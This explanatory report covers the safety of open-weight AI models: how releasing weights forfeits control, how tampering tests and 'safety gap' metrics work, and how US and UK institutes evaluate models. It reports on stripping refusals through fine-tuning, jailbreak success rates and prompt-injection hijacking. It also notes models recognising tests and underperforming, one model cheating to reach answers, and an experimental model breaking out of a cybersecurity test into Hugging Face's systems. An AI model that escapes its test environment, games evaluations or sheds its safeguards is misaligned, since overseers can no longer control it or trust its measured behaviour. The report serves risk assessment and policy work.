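# How governments and developers could cooperate on the safety and security of open-weight AI models

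## What changes when a model's weights are released

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves, including what it writes, whether its code works, and which requests it refuses. Kimi K3, a large model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and users can reach it only through a service.

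A developer that publishes a model's weights can still choose whether to share its code, documentation and training data, which is why the OECD's *AI openness* treats openness as a spectrum. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training data and code, so that others can study how the model was made and, with enough money, rebuild it. Most of the strongest downloadable models are not fully open, though newspapers and companies often call them "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that for AI the phrase mainly means open weights, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that public availability does not necessarily imply "meaningful openness". The weights matter most for safety because they are enough to run a model and to change it.

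People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its contracts, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing harmful requests. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm, and refusal is one kind. Developers train refusals into the weights, and those who run a model as a service add filters that scan requests, staff who look for abuse, and account bans. Published weights come without these additions, and anyone who fine-tunes the model can weaken or remove its refusals.

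### What the developer gives up

Suppose a company learns that a customer is using its closed model to write ransomware. It can shut down the account, search its logs for similar customers and tighten its filters the same day. If the customer had downloaded the weights instead, the company would probably never have heard about the ransomware.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe this loss in detail in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework was developed jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes some of the strongest open-weight models and so has a commercial stake in open release. Despite that stake, the framework plainly acknowledges that after release a developer cannot monitor who runs the model, spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source, and has no accounts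 to block. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it reaches only those who choose to install it.

The developer also cannot take the model back. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that there is no "kill switch". Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional, since a company can open a closed model whenever it likes but nobody can close an open one. A mistake that the company could fix in a closed service therefore lasts in published weights as long as anyone keeps a copy and wants to use it.

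Some of the resulting harm is deliberate. One person with the skill to remove a model's safeguards can publish the altered version, and others can then use it without having to do that work themselves. Other harm is accidental. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals. They also point out that a flaw in a popular model carries over to whatever others build on it, and that a developer who marks AI-generated text or images from its own service cannot make people who run the weights on their own computers do the same.

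The largest models need data-centre hardware, so the framework argues that the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That seems right for any given model on the day of its release, but it is not a safe assumption for long. On the general capability scale in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, Moonshot's current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 341 with 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 320 with 180 billion, about a fifteenth of the size.

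A developer controls every decision about a model until it releases the weights. Moonshot, for example, opened Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on October 23, 2026 and promised to publish the weights by November 4, as Willison (2026) recorded that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that they were on the website Hugging Face. Before publishing them, Moonshot could watch how people used the model and could still have decided against the release. Moonshot also said it had cut hacking data before the release to reduce the model's hacking skills, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Testing the unmodified model cannot show whether those skills would stay reduced after someone fine-tuned it on their own hacking data.

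### What others gain

Some research into how models work requires direct access to the weights, which outsiders have with an open-weight model but not with a closed service. Testers who have the weights can also attack the model with the same tools a real attacker would use, and independent researchers can check a developer's claims about its model against the model's behavior. But the weights alone do not reveal the training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the training from start to finish.

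Businesses and public bodies care more about control. A hospital or defence ministry that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send its records to another company. Amazon (2026), which released the open-weight model Ergo on December 1, said customers had told it that open weights gave them control, whether they wanted to run the model on their own hardware or train it on their own data. Developers can also adapt an open-weight model to languages and trades that the big companies neglect.

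Price also matters. The news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) describes a web-page design test in which Z.AI's GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2's list price was $4.40 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. A single design test is weak evidence of how the two models compare in general, but that limitation matters little to a buyer who mostly needs web pages.

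Releasing weights can also help defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the company behind the website just mentioned. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions prevented them from analysing some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, presents the incident as an example of the limits of developer-controlled safeguards. It is only one incident, and a model that will analyse malicious code for a defender will also do so for an attacker. Still, it is evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders.

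The last benefit is political. If only a few companies hold the most capable systems, everyone else depends on their prices, rules and judgement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes the closed approach as an oligopoly that widens the gap between nations. China has an interest in this argument because its companies lead in open weights. But Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has no such interest, told Hall he felt a similar unease about leaving the most powerful AI with a handful of firms.

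### Who controls what

Several other parties may come between a developer and the person who types a request, and each makes its own decisions. One organisation can hold more than one of these roles.

| Actor | What it decides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, built-in safeguards, tests before release, whether and when to publish, licence terms | Any view of the copies other people run |
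| Modifier | What to add, remove or compress, and whether to publish the result | Usually the developer's training data and unpublished test results |
| Model host | Which models to store or run, for whom, and which to take down | Any hold on copies that people have already downloaded |
| Application builder | Which version to use, what tools and data to connect, when to update | Full knowledge of how the model came about |
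| User | What to ask for and what to do with the answer | Often, any idea which model is underneath |
| Government | Legal duties, public purchasing, what secret knowledge to share with testers | Authority over developers and hosts abroad |

Modifiers far outnumber developers. They produce derivative models, which are changed versions of a released model, often republished. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone in the summer of 2026, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to Constellation Research. By autumn the count had passed 170,000, about what that rate would produce. Some modifiers are also large suppliers. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in compressed and ready-to-fine-tune versions. Someone who downloads one of those may be two or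 three steps away from the company that trained the original.

Some hosts store model files for download, and others run models for customers. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that customers can use Amazon's Ergo through the company's cloud service Bedrock or download the weights from Hugging Face. Amazon can refuse a customer on Bedrock, but it can't refuse someone who runs a downloaded copy of the same weights. Popular models have many hosted offerings. Artificial Analysis lists 18 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 29 for GLM-5.3, so a customer whom one provider turns away can try others.

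Application builders have gained influence as models have become agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can let the model read files and run code. The builder of that software sets those permissions, and the model's developer and host may never see them.

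Suppose someone in one country strips the safeguards from a Chinese model, a company in a second country hosts the stripped version, and a customer uses it against a hospital in a third. The hospital has evidence of the harm, the hosting company may have the logs, and the developer knows most about how the model works and what might have prevented the abuse. Three or four governments each have legal power over part of the case. None of these parties can do much with only its own information or authority. This is the practical reason for cooperating on open-weight models, whether one thinks the risks are large or small.

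### The main developers in late 2026

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Chinese companies hold the first twelve places in Artificial Analysis' ranking of large open-weight models, led by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Alibaba, Xiaomi and MiniMax are also among the twelve. Artificial Analysis' wider comparison, *开放权重模型比较*, which includes smaller models, has one American entry near the top, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. Amazon's Ergo is too new for the large-model ranking. By Amazon's own figures, it came second among open-weight models on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, scoring 74.2% against Kimi K3.1 Pro's 77.9%. The French company Mistral also competes, with Mistral Large 4.

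Chinese open-weight models are widely used. According to Hugging Face data reported by Xinhua, they made up 41% of downloads in the year to July 2026. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. A scheme for open-weight safety that excludes China would therefore miss many of the most widely used models.

### Policy since 2024

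The list looked different two years earlier. In its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, named Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as developers that had published weights, none of them Chinese. President Biden had commissioned the report through an executive order in October 2023, and NTIA gathered 332 public comments for it. The report remains the fullest official American treatment of whether a government should restrict open weights.

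NTIA considered restricting publication, monitoring the field while building the capacity to act, and accepting or even promoting openness. It recommended monitoring. It judged releases by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. By that test, the evidence did not show that restrictions were warranted or rule out a need for them later. NTIA's fact sheet (2024) limited the advice against restriction to "currently available systems".

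NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed that the government collect evidence on each specific risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the thresholds are crossed, with restrictions on weights among the possible actions. The agency doubted simple thresholds based on model size because Meta's Llama 3 8B had outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. It admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks. It also saw a timing problem, since restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open-weight model, but proof that the capability is dangerous may come only once some model has it.

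Any solution would depend on the interval between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated this interval at four to seven months for hacking skills, a figure Hedlin cites. That is a short time to write a rule, let alone agree on one with another country. Willison said Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher relative to the best closed models than any previous model that was open-weight or about to become so.

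American policy has moved toward testing, though mostly for closed models. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. On August 4 the White House showed the leading companies a testing framework that exempted American open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua's Chinese-language site reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026) that the framework asks developers to submit only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities, and that submission is voluntary. Open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jump. The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s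 New De Facto AI* that outsiders could not be certain which models it covers.

There is some logic in starting with closed models, which NTIA had wanted the government to test as an early sign of what open ones would soon be able to do. But this helps only if someone then examines the open model before its weights are released, because they cannot be recalled afterward. According to these accounts, the framework leaves out open models and so does not include that examination.

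The US government has so far used lighter tools than an outright ban on Chinese models. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, as of October, it had not placed their makers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The government relied instead on procurement bans and on support for American competitors, including the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative.

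### The dispute over joint arrangements

Those who favour joint arrangements, such as common tests before release or shared warnings after it, argue that because nobody can repair a bad release, the checks have to come first, and that no single company or government sees enough to do them well. Many of them want to preserve openness. Tse and colleagues would apply their framework only to the few open models near the frontier. Hedlin mentions predictions by some safety experts that governments will ban open-weight models "before too long", but thinks a ban would be a big mistake and wants the United States to build safer open models of its own. One reason Hedlin gives is that two countries that both publish frontier weights can make comparable promises, whereas an American proposal that bound only Chinese companies would look like an attempt to hold them back.

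Critics doubt that these measures would stop a determined attacker. In Hall's article, Stoica argued that limits on American developers would not keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* reports critics' warnings that restrictions could slow safety research, push talent and investment to more permissive countries, and leave the risk in place wherever other governments decline to follow. Even monitoring burdens companies, especially small ones. The software company Databricks told the agency that the biggest risks it saw were those a prohibition would create.

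Both sides accept that downloaded copies cannot be recalled. They disagree about how much a new release adds to the danger, and about whether enough developers would take part for a joint arrangement to matter. Assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available, helps with the first disagreement up to a point. But the OECD warns that if each release becomes the baseline for judging the next, tolerance for harm can gradually rise without anyone deciding that it should. Stoica's objection about participation is very strong against a restriction that one country adopts alone. An American limit on publishing weights would not have covered any of the top twelve models in the large-model ranking. The objection has less force against sharing test results or warnings about flaws, which can help those who receive them even when some developers don't take part. It has much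 more force against a common threshold for stopping releases, because a single capable developer who ignores the threshold can make the same capability available to everyone.

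## Testing for the worst that others could make of a model

Developers usually test the version of a model that they plan to release. That makes sense for a closed model, because customers will use that version with its safeguards in place. For an open-weight model, the same test gives only a lower bound on the danger. If the model helps a tester break into a server, it can help a criminal do the same. But if it refuses or fails, a criminal may still succeed with a modified copy, because fine-tuning can remove refusals and add skills.

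Fine-tuning can add skills to a model, as it did with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made the model solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model. The training included practice on hacking tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic, a competitor, later tested both models on 100 tasks that involved taking full control of a program. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because it judged the model too dangerous, scored 6%. Someone who tested GLM-5.2 as released would have seen no sign of the ability that further training produced. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff and computers, but any who did could have started from the same weights.

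In a tampering test, testers modify the model themselves before they measure it. Tse and colleagues consider this kind of worst-case testing necessary before an open release.

### How a tampering test works

Testers first decide what harm they are worried about and what the attacker can afford. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues imagined a technically skilled group with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, which could not build such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They studied biology and hacking, and left out AI self-improvement because the model was not close to a dangerous level there.

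Next, the testers modify the model. They can train it to stop refusing and to be better at the harmful task itself. The OpenAI team did both, using the company's most effective in-house training methods. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and did no worse on a general science test. The team also trained the model to use a web browser, since earlier work had found that browsing greatly improved results in biology.

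The testers then measure what the modified model can do. They can't ask it to help build a weapon and see whether the weapon works, so they give it substitute tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol or solving puzzles from hacking competitions. Comparing its scores with those of human experts on the same tasks helps the testers interpret the results.

The last step is to compare the result with a baseline, usually the best models that people can already get. OpenAI's team chose three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and the company's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

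### What the safeguards were hiding

The safety gap is the difference that safeguards make to what an attacker can get from a model:

*safety gap = capability with safeguards removed − capability with safeguards intact*

Measuring a model's dangerous capabilities directly would require a set of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing such a set could itself be dangerous. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies two simpler measures. Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions on relevant knowledge that a model gets right, and compliance is the share of dangerous requests that it answers. For example, a hypothetical model with 80% accuracy and 5% compliance scores 0.04. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 90% without changing accuracy, the score rises to 0.72. The safety gap is the difference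 between the two scores, 0.68.

The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tried this on Meta's Llama 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Within the Llama family, accuracy on biology questions rose from around 55% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion). Removing the safeguards barely affected accuracy but raised compliance from under 5% for most models to as much as 95%. The combined score then rose with model size. With safeguards intact, it had stayed roughly level, because the larger models knew more but also refused more reliably. Someone who tested only the released versions could therefore have concluded that the largest model was about as safe as the smallest.

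Tampering with a model by fine-tuning it typically lowered the quality of its answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. But another method, which edits the weights without any training, left the quality about the same, so attackers will not necessarily end up with a worse model.

The combined score is crude. Each knowledge question has four possible answers, so a model that guessed at random and complied with every request would still score about 0.25. Multiplying accuracy by compliance also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge could overstate the danger. They tested only two model families, and far stronger models have since been released. The basic finding that refusals can hide a model's knowledge without removing it doesn't depend much on these limitations.

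A dangerous model can have a small safety gap, because the gap only estimates how much ordinary testing misses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was given, although it was only a few months behind leading closed models on such tasks. Its safety gap on those tasks would be close to zero, because there were no refusals to remove.

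Testers now make similar comparisons for closed models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the nonprofit tested the same OpenAI model with different sets of safeguards, including a version with no biological safeguards. With the separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of them. This happened in the weeks before the November 2026 launch. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, OpenAI could also have fixed the service after launch.

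### What a release adds

The safety gap compares a model with itself. To decide whether to publish, a developer also needs an estimate of marginal risk. By early 2025 there was broad agreement that this was the right way to judge openness, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Testers usually approximate it like this:

*marginal risk ≈ worst-case capability − best capability already available*

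This is an approximation because harm also depends on things a test score doesn't measure, such as how cheap and easy a model is to run and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

In biology, tampering made a clear difference to gpt-oss. On a written test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one beat the expert baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had judged another of its models, o3, to be below its "High" risk level. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

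The hacking results were much weaker. After training on 264 puzzles, gpt-oss scored slightly higher on professional-level ones, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. None of the models completed any simulated network attack without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts against a private copy of some software, but would have trouble doing so unnoticed on a live system.

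Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance the frontier. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. But the team did not tamper with the rival open-weight models used for comparison. Tampering would probably have raised their scores too, so the baseline was probably too low and the marginal risk overstated. A more skilled attacker might also have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. In that case OpenAI underestimated the worst case, which would understate the marginal risk, and nobody knows which error was bigger.

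The hacking result in particular is out of date. Much of what held gpt-oss back was general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, struggling with its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. Training on hacking puzzles could do little to fix these. GLM-5.3 came from a model that was already far better at long tasks, which is probably part of why hacking practice helped it so much more. A developer in 2026 cannot assume that its model would gain as little from such training as gpt-oss did.

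The closest recent counterpart is a test of Inkling and Inkling-Small by the American company Thinking Machines, described in its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The fine-tuned versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release and found no capability that would meaningfully raise the risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allowed. The company went beyond comparing scores by considering whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. However, the post gives no scores, so readers cannot see how close the comparison was. It also describes training the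 models to comply but does not mention the kind of intensive biology or hacking training that OpenAI tried.

The answer can also depend on which models count as "already available". On Anthropic's 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored two points below Mythos Preview and four points above GLM-5.2. If Mythos Preview counts, GLM-5.3 added no new ability on this test. But only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, and a criminal gang was unlikely to be among them. GLM-5.2 is the better comparison for such a gang, so the four-point improvement represents an ability the gang didn't have before.

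The evidence is mixed on whether closed models should count as available to attackers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in that result, but it does suggest that a well-protected closed model is not really available to attackers. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to an experiment that used fine-tuning to weaken the safeguards of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, and argues that the same risk exists wherever a company lets customers fine-tune its models. Such a company can watch those customers and cut them off, but it still has a good reason to run its own tampering test.

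### How small additions accumulate

Even careful testing cannot prevent the gradual rise in tolerated harm that the OECD warned about. Suppose the best downloadable model can do 20% of the tasks in a hacking test, and five companies then release models one after another. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Release | Worst-case score | Rise over the best model already available | Rise over the first baseline of 20 |
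|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 27 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| D | 34 | 4 | 14 |
| E | 38 | 4 | 18 |

A rule that allowed any release adding less than five points would allow all five. After the last one, attackers could download a model that completes nearly twice as many tasks as before, although no single release added much. Measurement error makes this worse. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several points wide. With margins like that, each of these companies could honestly report that its model was not clearly different from the one before.

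Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump. The simplest precaution is to report both the rise over the best model already available and the rise over a baseline with a fixed date.

Defenders of marginal risk can rightly reply that once anyone can download D, stopping E prevents only the last four points. The company behind E would bear the whole burden of holding back, and attackers would lose very little, so no developer can solve the problem alone. The total depends on what all five do, so they would have to agree on the fixed baseline and on what should happen when a model gets too far above it.

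The baseline moves even faster if testers include closed models in it. Open-weight models have lagged closed ones in general capability by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the lag in hacking has shrunk from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. So an open-weight developer whose model was far more capable than any other open one might only have to wait a few months before the model's marginal risk looked small compared with the closed models then available.

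### Whether testers can find the worst case

Wallace and colleagues hoped to find the upper limit of misuse for gpt-oss, but they acknowledged several ways they might have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, and they did not try adding back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A tampering test gives a higher lower bound on a model's potential for misuse than an ordinary test does, but it cannot prove that nobody will do better.

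Test results also depend heavily on the method of tampering. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain that a safeguard can hold up against one form of tampering and fail against another, and that even the settings of a single fine-tuning run can change the result. Most research has looked at fine-tuning, but people can also compress a model, merge it with another or edit its weights. Testing every combination would take too many resources, and nobody yet knows which ones testers can safely skip. *TamperBench*, designed to make results more comparable, covers 21 open-weight models and nine forms of tampering, with many settings for each, and measures both safety and usefulness. Even so, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case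 behaviour rigorously.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data does not remove the need for such tests. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering worked well on models of proteins, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper. Testers who withhold the tools and documents an attacker would have are likely to underestimate what the model can do.

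Models may also recognise tests and behave differently during them. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters, and reports that recognition increases predictably with size. A model that refuses more or performs worse when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Testers with access to the weights can train the model to comply and reward it for solving the tasks. This should reduce any deliberate underperformance, though it is not guaranteed to, and it helps much less in testing how a model would behave on its own initiative.

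Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that looks up a solution has not shown that it could break into a system when there is no solution to look up. For this reason, OpenAI's team blocked web pages that contained answers to its puzzles.

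For refusals, the worst case is close to the ordinary one, though some critics may find worst-case tests too pessimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated attackers are a concern. But most users don't need the skill if someone else has removed the safeguards for them, and Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says that about 7,000 models with deliberately removed safeguards already exist. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, according to Vonk. Far fewer people could give a model million-dollar training in biology or hacking, so a developer should report that case separately.

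### How much testing to ask for

Very few developers do any of this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Inkling's developer has since reported doing the same.

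Full testing is expensive, which is one reason to make testing proportional to risk. A university group could not afford to publish a small model that adds nothing to what attackers can already do if every developer had to match OpenAI's effort. But with no such requirement for anyone, the strongest models would keep coming out with only ordinary tests. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for a tiered approach in which more advanced systems face stricter conditions before release.

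*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which covers AI models in general, says that a test should provide enough information to justify its burden, and that regulators should prefer the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. Researchers would need to publish the costs of their tests along with the results so that others can make these comparisons.

Testing of open-weight models could start with a cheap test. The Safety Gap Toolkit is free, and on one machine with eight high-end graphics processors it can remove safeguards from models with up to about 300 billion parameters. A small developer could use it to check what its model does when it no longer refuses requests. If the model's dangerous capabilities were far below those of models people can already download, there would be little reason to demand more testing. If they came close, the developer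 would have to extend the test by training the model in the dangerous domain, giving it realistic tools and bringing in outside testers. Kimi K3 is about nine times the size the toolkit can currently handle, but a company that can train such a model can afford a better test.

"Far below" would have to mean a wide margin, since cheap tests miss more and further training raised GLM-5.2's score on Anthropic's tasks from zero to 4%. The decision should also be based on measured capability rather than model size, which NTIA noted is an unreliable guide.

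Modifiers are the hardest group to fit into such a scheme. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has a practical way to run tampering tests on thousands of models. Testing in proportion to risk would at least reduce the number of tests. Most of Qwen's many derivatives probably add nothing dangerous and could go without a tampering test, but a derivative trained on hacking tasks would need one even if the original model had passed.

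## Government testing and how countries could share it

Few developers run tampering tests, but governments can examine a model themselves once its weights are public. In the UK, AISI does this work. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" (Dinner, 2026, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*). The centre published its main evaluations of Chinese models under the name CAISI.

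### What the institutes have tested

In 2025 CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models and concluded that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking that November, CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how such a test works. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it needed nothing from Z.ai. It used a compressed version of the model, which seemed to be the one Z.ai served to customers. To check that the model was running properly, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It then ran the model on both public tests and tests that it keeps secret.

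One of the public tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but when CAISI gave it ten attack-building tasks without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. However, it was probably better than other open-weight models at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads.

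The secret tests matter because a developer can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public software engineering test, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a secret software test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%. PortBench may be better at separating strong models, so the wider gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions. But CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

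In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. Moonshot had made the model available on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before that deadline. The institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, but never gained full control of the target program. The best closed models gained full control on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

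They also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. But the simulated network has no defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

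None of these evaluations tested tampering. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals removed, and AISI made no special effort to elicit the full capabilities of the open models it tested. The results are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

### How far behind, and what the delay is worth

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. Its testers find the earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open one and count the months between the two releases. AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require a decade of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit on how much text it could process. AISI also used longer simulated attacks, including The Last Ones.

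CAISI has to compare models that have not all taken the same tests, so it borrows a method that examiners use for students. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results and converts the abilities to a points scale. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With a gap that large, GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

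| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
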